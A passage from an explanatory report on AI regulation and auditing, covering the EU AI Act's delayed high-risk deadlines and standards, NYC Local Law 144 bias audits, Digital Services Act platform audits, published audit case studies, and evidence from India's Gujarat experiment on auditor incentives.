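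The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the Commission proposed to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the legislators chose fixed dates instead. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, 16 months later than originally planned, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I, a year later than planned. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for Annex III.

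Fixed dates let companies plan and prevent a slow committee from postponing the law indefinitely, but the duties could begin before all the standards exist. The European Parliament and Council tell the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time. In February the Commission said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps but had no plans at that stage to write common specifications.

The effect of missing harmonised standards depends on the type of AI system. Without them, a provider of biometric identification software must go to a notified body, which brings more outside scrutiny. A vendor of hiring software still does its own assessment, but it has less guidance on how to test for bias, and the authorities have no agreed text to compare its choices with.

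The delay also benefits systems that reach the market before the high-risk duties begin. If the vendor first sells its ranking tool in November 2027, those duties will apply only if the vendor later changes the design significantly. It can keep selling the same version to new customers in 2028 and beyond without a conformity assessment. Regular updates may end this exemption, but the vendor will be the first to judge whether a change is significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

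### EN 18286, the first standard for the Act

In July 2026 CEN and CENELEC announced the publication of EN 18286:2026, the first standard written to support the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for building and maintaining a quality management system in any organisation that provides AI systems, whatever its sector. The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN/CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, and announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

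EN 18286 corresponds to Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have written policies and procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. Providers must also set out which managers and staff are responsible for each. The European consumer body ANEC, quoted in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), says the standard turns legal requirements into processes that others can verify and includes measures on risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity.

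The Commission had also considered ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose but rejected it because it has a different objective and a different concept of risk. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include threats to a company's own goals, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 may still help a vendor organise its records, but it does not create a presumption of conformity.

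If the CV vendor follows EN 18286, the authorities will presume that its quality management system complies with Article 17, but not that its data are suitable or its ranking tool accurate. When EN 18286 came out, the standards for most of the Commission's request had not yet been published. The request also covers data governance, technical documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment, and JTC 21 is writing a separate standard on risk management. The work on data governance matters most for hiring because it covers the duty to examine data for bias.

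The vendor has to buy the standard from a catalogue such as iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). However, in a case brought by the campaign group Public.Resource.Org, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards on request. EN 18286 has been in the Official Journal since October, so a rejected applicant who wants to know what the vendor promised to do should be able to ask the Commission for a copy.

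### Should technical committees decide questions of rights?

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised this arrangement in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They argued that much of the real rule-making would take place in standardisation, where private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights would make choices that depend on values.

The CV tool shows why this is hard to avoid. If JTC 21 writes a bias standard that requires equal error rates, the committee makes the political choice to favor them over equal selection rates. If the standard lets each provider choose a metric, the provider makes that choice instead, and may gain a presumption of conformity by following the standard's procedure.

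The Commission's review criteria provide reasons both for and against including a specific metric in a standard. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, which favours a specific metric. It should also avoid interpreting the law, but a committee can hardly set a threshold for acceptable bias without taking a view on what legally counts as discrimination. The Commission says it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the correct procedure and meets the legal requirements. If several metrics would meet them, the committee chooses which to use.

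Legislators could specify a metric in the law, as New York City did for hiring tools. Doing this for every use in Annex III would be harder, and a metric that suits hiring might not suit medical triage or credit. Legislators could still require the committee or the provider to publish the reasons for its choice of metric.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that studies corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the standards work and that the public couldn't find out whom the experts worked for. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open up the committee's minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests.

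The group relied partly on a 2016 ruling by the Court of Justice, *James Elliott Construction*, which treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. The group argued that if the standards are law, the people who write them should work as openly as other lawmakers.

In its February 2026 reply, the Commission agreed that it must monitor the work closely. It said seven officials had registered as observers in JTC 21, where they could attend meetings and explain the law but could not vote or draft. The Commission accepted that the 2024 ruling applied to finished, cited standards, but said it did not apply to drafts or minutes because these have no legal effect. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Anyone can comment on a draft during a public enquiry before the committee completes it.

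The law clearly distinguishes a draft from a cited standard, but this distinction limits the practical value of openness. Once the Commission has cited a standard, the public can read it without learning which alternatives the committee rejected or who argued against them. The public enquiry comes earlier, but as with ISO's comment process, outsiders may not know that a draft exists.

On industry's influence, the Commission argued that standards work requires technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts in JTC 21. This evidence is limited because an independent may be a consultant with industry clients, and the Commission admitted that it had no official statistics on experts' affiliations. The committee's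 online platform shows only one affiliation for each expert, the national standards body that appointed them.

Other interests do take part. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group responsible for the quality management standard. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. But their resources are modest. The Commission gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year and ANEC €1.37 million for all their standards work, of which AI is only one part. The environmental group ECOS, which receives €833,000, mostly follows the AI work without joining the technical discussions.

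The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that she found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But she stressed that the process should be transparent because the standards will play a key role in applying the law, and she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open. Her office publicised the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

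The decision weakens the claim that nobody supervises the committee, but it does not settle Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's objection. The Commission can supervise a private committee properly and still let it decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable. The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, and CEN and CENELEC follow their own confidentiality rules.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the one that governs European standardisation. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), it would speed up the process and give smaller companies more say. The European Parliament and the Council could use the proposal to add rules on experts' affiliations and working documents. But a faster process could also make participation harder for some groups, since a small organisation would have less time to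 read a draft and find an expert to respond.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the one the CV tool is built on. The strictest apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Illinois law. There were no harmonised standards for meeting these rules, so independent experts drew up a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025.

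Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test such a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A developer need not appoint evaluators if it can show that the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early enough and could not find anyone qualified. The second exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but it weakens the commitment for unusual risks, which few outsiders have the skills to test.

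These evaluators test the model but do not fully audit whether the developer keeps its promises. The code leaves much of that auditing to the developer. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the developer must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the work is adequate. An internal audit team can provide this assurance, with outside help where appropriate.

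A developer that signs the code can rely on it to show how it complies with the Act, if the Commission has assessed the code as adequate. Signing does not create a presumption of conformity, and the Commission's AI Office can still investigate whether the developer has met its legal duties.

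## What happened when AI audits were carried out?

The available evidence comes from companies that volunteered for audits, researchers who tested products without permission, and two laws that already require audits: New York City's Local Law 144 and the EU's Digital Services Act. The EU's requirements for high-risk AI systems and the Illinois audit requirement have not taken effect yet, so they have produced no audits.

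### AstraZeneca: an audit of processes

AstraZeneca's board published five principles in November 2020. The company's AI was to be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and "human-centric and socially beneficial". A year later the company hired a professional services firm to check how far staff had adopted the principles. Mökander and Floridi joined the weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people involved.

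The firm reviewed the company's overall governance and then looked at selected AI projects in depth. Its auditors interviewed managers and developers and read samples of their documents. They asked open-ended questions, such as what evidence would show that a system was fair, because they learned more from follow-up questions than from a checklist. They did not examine source code, datasets or model outputs, which surprised some employees. One said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" An audit like this can show whether a team follows its procedures, but not how its system affects patients.

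AstraZeneca struggled to decide which systems the principles covered. Internal auditors worried that a narrow definition of AI would miss risks, while some managers and statisticians feared new paperwork for methods they had used for years. The company settled the matter by giving examples instead of a definition. The principles cover an automated test that helps assign patients to groups in a clinical trial, but not a statistical test that a researcher runs during data analysis.

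The examples helped staff classify their own projects but did not give the company a full list of its AI systems. The auditors therefore relied on the business to identify projects for in-depth review and had no such list to check the selection against. Nothing suggests that managers hid the worst projects.

AstraZeneca's rules called for robust, inclusive training data, but neither the company nor the auditors could fully see how outside suppliers had trained their models. One employee had asked a partner for the training data but did not get it. Mökander and Floridi warn that if a company applies its principles only to in-house systems, teams may outsource the most sensitive projects.

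The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, roughly a year's work for one person, even though it involved no technical tests. About four full-time staff had worked on AI governance during 2020 and 2021, but some parts of the company still didn't know about the compliance document when the auditors arrived.

The approaching audit prompted some changes. Managers discussed the principles with their teams, and business units developed procedures to show that they were following the principles. One interviewee worried that preparing for the audit was distracting people from the reason for having them.

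Mökander and Floridi did not measure whether any AI system became fairer or safer. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral research, as the paper discloses. The auditors' report was for the company's own decision-makers, so the public has a detailed account of the process but cannot check the auditors' findings. In *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, a thesis that includes the case, Mökander (2023) warns that hard-to-verify claims about audits may do more harm than good by creating a false sense of security.

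### pymetrics and HireVue: audits of hiring products

The hiring firm pymetrics gave its auditors much deeper technical access. Job applicants played computer games that measured traits such as attention and attitude to risk, and the firm's software compared their results with those of an employer's successful staff. The company said it tested each model against the four-fifths rule before an employer used it.

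Christo Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, checked that claim using pymetrics' source code and data. They confirmed that the company ran the fairness test and that its models did not use applicants' race or sex as inputs. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite the team as an example of a "collaborative auditor".

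The audit gave stronger evidence than interviews could have, but on a narrow question. It did not establish whether the games identified people who would do the job well. The company also paid for the work, and some of its employees co-authored the paper. Wilson and colleagues disclosed these ties and described their methods, so readers could judge the result.

In January 2021 HireVue, which sells software for assessing job interviews, publicised a review by the consultancy ORCAA as evidence that its assessments were fair. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, objected that HireVue had overstated the result. ORCAA had reviewed one use of the product, a ready-made assessment for people early in their careers, and had not examined the facial analysis that had attracted much of the criticism of HireVue. HireVue announced at about the same time that it had stopped using facial analysis.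 Anyone who wanted to read ORCAA's report had to accept restrictions on its use.

The dispute was mainly about how the audit was publicized. A narrow audit can be sound, but job applicants who see only a press release may think the audit covers every version of the product. ORCAA had little control over how its client described the work.

### Testing products without permission

Researchers had already shown that they could audit some commercial AI products without the makers' help. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products made the most mistakes on women with darker skin.

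Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), after all three companies had released new versions of their systems. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first study.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
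| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The follow-up is still some of the clearest evidence that products improved after an audit. The companies named in the original audit were publicly embarrassed by a specific fault that they could fix and outsiders could retest. The two companies that had not been named did worse than those that had.

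The comparison does not prove that the audit caused the whole improvement. The first round did not include Amazon and Kairos, so their products might also have been improving, from a worse starting point. The named companies knew which photographs the researchers had used, and their products might have improved more on those than on other faces. Such software could do harm even when it is accurate, so a lower error rate doesn't settle whether anyone should use it.

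The method works best when outsiders can buy or borrow the product and know the right answers. A rejected job applicant usually does not know the right answers and cannot test the product. For example, she cannot send a thousand invented CVs through an employer's private system.

### Research in 2026

More recent work has tried to combine AstraZeneca's attention to organisations with pymetrics' attention to products. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure in which an outside assessor interviews everyone from senior managers to the people a system affects, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then rates the process and outcome of each stage of the system's life separately, on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". In the final report, the assessor gives the whole system one of four grades. The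 lowest grade means the assessor did not have enough access to judge the system.

Two members of the research team tried the procedure on two systems. The first was a tool for labelling business documents that a large private firm had developed and already abandoned. They interviewed four people at the firm. One blamed pressure from business leaders to show that they were doing something with AI, and another described "building something that no one was asking for". The developers had not adequately consulted the intended users, who responded badly to the tool in testing. An assessment before development began could have found this problem much more cheaply.

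The second system, still in testing, helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed seven people and learned that front-line staff had no way to find out how the model affected people who needed housing. Three successive teams had worked on the system, and one interviewee struggled to remember decisions made much earlier.

A test of the model's accuracy would probably have missed these useful findings, but the trial covered only part of the procedure. Kim and colleagues did not collect data on the systems' performance, so they could not properly test the ratings for outcomes. They also did not interview anyone who needed housing, and one front-line worker doubted that people in that position would understand the questions.

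The team found six specialists in AI auditing and governance through personal and professional contacts. They mostly thought the procedure was sound and easy to learn, but were less sure that companies would use it. One, a lawyer at a large car company, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to a third-party assessment. Kim and colleagues conclude that companies currently lack the incentives to do so. The study was funded by NIST and a research centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells AI assurance services.

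The review by Davis and colleagues suggests that trials of AI audits are fairly rare. They searched for publications on auditing whole AI systems, including how a system's parts work together and how people use the system. From 4,259 search results and other documents, many of them duplicates, they selected 58. Of these, 65.5% proposed or described an approach instead of applying an existing one.

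Even audits described as covering a whole system sometimes tested only the model. Davis and colleagues point to a paper on skin-cancer software that reports the model's sensitivity, the share of cancers it detects, as evidence about the system. A hospital would also need to know whether doctors see the result in time and how they act on it. Technical performance was the most common subject, covered in 69% of the 58 documents. Only 6.9% assessed oversight, meaning whether people had clear authority over decisions.

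The review covers only literature published in English up to November 2024, so it leaves out private audits. It is a more reliable guide to what researchers write about than to what audit firms do. Still, a company that wants to audit a complete system will find many more proposals than tested methods.

### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, was the first law to require companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains that an employer may not use a covered tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and notified candidates. The audit must come from an independent auditor.

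For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the whole sample's median.

The median can be a poor stand-in for the cutoff an employer uses. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and 55% of the men and 45% of the women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, the ratio could be much lower, but the audit does not calculate the ratio at that cutoff.

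Local Law 144 does not set a minimum impact ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.40 has met the audit requirement and may keep using the tool under that law. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, but a low ratio is not a violation. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and the published ratio could help someone sue.

The audit also covers only race and sex, so a tool could reject nearly every disabled or older applicant without affecting the required figures. Because of this limited scope, *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, calls it a "disparate impact" audit instead of a "bias audit".

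### Why so few employers published an audit

Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audits. They found 18 employers with audit reports and 13 with the required notices to applicants. Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives similar proportions for 267 employers, of which 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

These figures look like mass disobedience, but they might not be. A tool is covered only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules limit this to three situations:

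- the employer relies only on the tool's output;
- it gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- it uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including human judgement.

An employer could therefore let software rank 10,000 applicants, have a recruiter look through the list, and decide that the software did not carry the most weight. Nobody outside the company could easily check that decision. NYSSCPA's *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) quoted Jacob Metcalf, a co-author of the study, as saying that employers have "almost unlimited discretion" over whether the law covers them. An earlier draft of the rules would have covered most such tools.

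One lawyer told ION Analytics, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, that several clients put their audits aside after the final rules came out in April 2023 because they thought people were sufficiently involved in their decisions. That may have been a fair reading of the rules.

Other employers stopped using the tools or avoided them from the start, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Some may have commissioned an audit and disliked the result. Wright and colleagues suggest that a lawyer might advise a client to risk breaking Local Law 144 instead of publishing figures that could support a discrimination case.

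A website with no audit posted looks the same in all these cases. Employers have so much discretion over whether the law covers them that a missing audit doesn't show that anyone broke it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance."

For *Auditing Work*, Lara Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and similarly found that the law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor. Employers, vendors and auditors decided these questions themselves. Auditors also had trouble getting data and worried that less scrupulous competitors would choose whichever data gave the best result. Groves and colleagues also reviewed public comments on the draft rules and found that industry lobbying had helped to narrow the law's scope.

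### What the published audits show

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to early November 2024. In hundreds of hours of searching, they found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. New York City had no public register of the audits, and some employers replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. The researchers found 25 reports for 2023, but they found matching 2024 reports for only 13 of them.

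Just over half the audits (53%) contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, and all the low ratios involved race or combinations of race and sex. This and the earlier finding by Wright and colleagues that 96% of ratios were above 0.8 can both be true, because one counts audits and the other counts individual ratios. Wright and colleagues' 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If 4% of them are low, the average report contains about one low ratio. An employer could accurately advertise that nearly all its ratios meet the four-fifths rule while one group does badly.

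Missing data make even the good results uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and the auditor left those people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference they could make. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate must lie between these limits:

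*s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*)

The lower limit is the result if all the unidentified applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them all. The upper limit is the result if they all belong to the group and the tool selected them all.

Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, for an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 180 out of 500, or 36%, and the ratio would fall to 0.72. If it selected them all, the women's rate would be 56%, higher than the men's 50%.

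Under the extreme assumption that the missing applicants all belonged to one group, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that this is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. A reported ratio of 0.85 is therefore imprecise when the auditor knew little about half the applicants, though neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools failed the four-fifths rule.

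Some audits had little connection to the employer's own hiring. The rules allow an auditor to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and to use "test data" when historical data is insufficient. Reports for JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses of HireVue tools. That may be lawful, but an applicant to JetBlue could learn little from such a report about how JetBlue uses the tool. In at least one case, the test data consisted of fake applicants with randomly generated scores, so the audit was almost certain to find groups equal regardless of how the tool treats real applicants.

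More than half the audits (54%) also contained a plain error, an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor compares every group with the most selected one. One vendor overstated what its audit had shown, writing that the audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group.

The lead author works for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group with an interest in stronger rules, but the team published its data and code, so others can check the figures. Employers' control over which audits the public could see is a more serious limit. If they withheld the worst ones, the published results make the tools in use look better than they are.

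### Enforcement in New York

The city did little at first to find out who was breaking the law. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote their 2025 paper. In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective".

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls were misrouted and never reached the department.

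The department had also looked at the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training, written procedures, and interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate.

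Enforcement may now become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a department with a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Sam Levine, its commissioner since early 2026, used to lead consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The department's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, prices and subscriptions, and WilmerHale advises companies to list any automated hiring tools they use. This is evidence that the department has more capacity to enforce the law, but not yet that audits have become more common or better.

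Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require notices about its use, according to a briefing from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Local Law 144, by contrast, mainly requires employers to measure bias and make disclosures.

### Yearly audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a broader kind of audit. Under Article 37, very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, must pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers the Act's duties in areas such as illegal content, advertising and researchers' access to data. It also covers the duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks from the algorithms that recommend posts and videos.

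The first audit reports came out in late 2024. Large professional firms carried out many of the audits. For example, EY audited Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X.

The framework differs from New York's in three ways that affect what an audit can achieve. The European Commission designates the services that must comply, so a platform cannot decide for itself that it is exempt. The auditor must give an overall opinion, which can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the platform has one month after receiving the auditor's recommendations to set out what it will do about them. It may reject a recommendation, but it must give reasons and describe any alternative measures. The platform must also publish the audit report and its response.

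A single negative conclusion on one duty makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that fails one duty can receive the same overall opinion as a platform that fails ten. Comparing platforms therefore requires reading the conclusions on each duty.

Some of those duties are also hard to audit. An auditor can check whether a platform has a working advertising archive or a contact point for users. But the Act requires measures against systemic risks to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and auditors have no agreed test for whether a change to a recommendation algorithm has reduced harm to teenagers by a reasonable amount. If auditors cannot reach a conclusion, they must explain why in the report. Explaining this is more honest than giving a pass based on weak criteria, but it leaves the public without an answer on some of the most important risks.

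The Commission can investigate and fine a platform whatever its auditor concludes. In December 2025 it issued the first fine under the Act, charging X €120 million for the misleading design of its blue checkmarks, gaps in its advertising archive and barriers to researchers' access to data. The Commission had opened that investigation in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports came out, so the audits did not prompt it, though they could have added evidence later.

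### Which differences come from the framework?

| Case | Who decided that an audit was needed? | What could outsiders see? | What changed afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca | The company | Researchers' account of the process | Managers promoted the principles; effects on AI systems are unknown |
| pymetrics | The company | Published methods and findings | The audit mainly confirmed existing checks |
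| Face classification | Outside researchers | Methods and error rates | All three named companies reduced their errors |
| Local Law 144 | The city, though employers judge whether they are covered | A summary of impact ratios, where the employer posts one | No known enforcement action by 2025; effects on hiring are unknown |
| Digital Services Act | The EU | The audit report and the platform's response | Platforms must answer recommendations; the effect on users is hard to isolate |

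Some of these differences follow from the rules. New York employers can publish a low impact ratio and change nothing because the law has no pass mark. They can often avoid an audit because they decide whether their own tools are covered. Better auditors would not solve either problem. The Digital Services Act avoids both to some extent, since the Commission decides which platforms are covered and the platforms must respond to a bad result.

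Publication rules also explain why the faults of required audits are better known. Gerchick and colleagues could find missing data and random scores because employers had to post their results. AstraZeneca had no such duty, so outsiders can't tell whether its auditors did better or worse work. The known faults therefore don't show that companies audit themselves more carefully when no law requires it.

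The companies that volunteered are unlikely to be typical. pymetrics already had a fairness test when it invited researchers in, and a vendor without one would have had less reason to invite them. Its good result may therefore reflect which companies volunteer more than the effects of cooperation. The named face-classification companies improved after bad publicity, but the study could not separate the effect of publicity from ordinary technical progress.

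In New York, two explanations for the shortage of audits are hard to separate. The narrow definition let employers legally avoid audits, and weak enforcement meant that those who were covered risked little by skipping them. Stricter enforcement could help show which mattered more. If many more audits appear while the definition stays the same, employers had probably been ignoring the law. If not, either most employers are outside the law's scope or the city still cannot prove that they are covered, and it would need to inspect how they use their tools to find out which.

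## Who may audit AI systems, and who checks the auditors?

In most places, anyone may sell an AI audit. ISO/IEC 42006 sets experience requirements for people who certify management systems, and New York City requires independent auditors for hiring tools. But no licence covers the whole field, and no authority can ban a careless auditor from it. Readers of an audit report therefore have to judge for themselves whether the auditor was free to report bad news, saw enough evidence and had the skill to interpret it.

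### When the audited company chooses and pays

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. Illinois kept this arrangement for frontier developers, and the EU's Digital Services Act also makes platforms pay for their yearly audits. This gives auditors a reason to be lenient, since leniency may help them keep the client and attract others. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the result, but Brundage and colleagues point out that such a rule is not enough. An auditor on a fixed fee may still expect to lose next year's contract if its report is unfavorable.

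The conflict is greater in a market with few customers. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees typically counts as a threat to its independence. A specialist firm whose only clients were four frontier developers paying equal fees would get 25% of its fees from each. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small organisations that can easily become dependent on the companies whose products they evaluate.

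Evaluators that take no money from developers still need the developers' permission to test unreleased models. A developer that dislikes a report can invite a different evaluator next time, so even a charity has a reason to soften its findings.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest causal evidence on this conflict comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures emissions and reports to both the plant and the state regulator.

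The rules required auditors to have technical degrees and to get a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three consecutive years, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. In practice, plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant. Many auditors apparently didn't take all the readings they reported.

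Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected 233 plants for the new system, and the other 240 continued to hire and pay their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

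- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

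Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. The improvement remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems. The same firms reported more truthfully when their incentives changed, so better auditors do not explain the result.

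About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the experiment, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of it came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

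### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they could not measure how much each contributed. They argue that the parts reinforced one another. A plant could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings. Even with repeat checks, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if plants could choose whom to hire. They also caution that the result may not apply to other industries.

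AI auditing has much the same conflict of interest, but the remedy would be harder to copy. Two engineers can measure the smoke from one chimney and expect similar numbers. A second auditor could likewise recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratio from the same records, so random rechecks would suit New York's bias audits fairly well. Whether a frontier developer has "substantially complied" with its own safety framework is more a matter of judgement, and two honest auditors could disagree.

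Random assignment also requires a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had dozens of certified firms that could all take the same readings. But frontier AI evaluators often specialise, for example in biological risks or in whether models deceive their users, so a random draw could assign a team without the relevant expertise.

Finally, the plants had a regulator that punished bad results. New York City does not penalise an employer for a low impact ratio, so a more truthful audit there might change the published figure without changing the tool. The experiment is good evidence that how auditors are paid and assigned affects what they report, but weaker evidence that AI companies would respond by behaving better.

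Insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry could pay for audits instead of the audited company, without requiring random assignment. Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, because an insurer loses money if an auditor understates a risk. They do not recommend a specific model, since there is little evidence on any of them, but they want to see progress by the end of 2026.

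The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by developers or by assessors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, because government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test models, but developers do select most of the private assessors.

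### Jobs, donors and desks

Fees are only one source of influence on auditors. In December 2025, several organisations that evaluate frontier models, including METR, Transluce and AVERI, founded the AI Evaluator Forum. Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, including that evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest and that their payment must not depend on the results.

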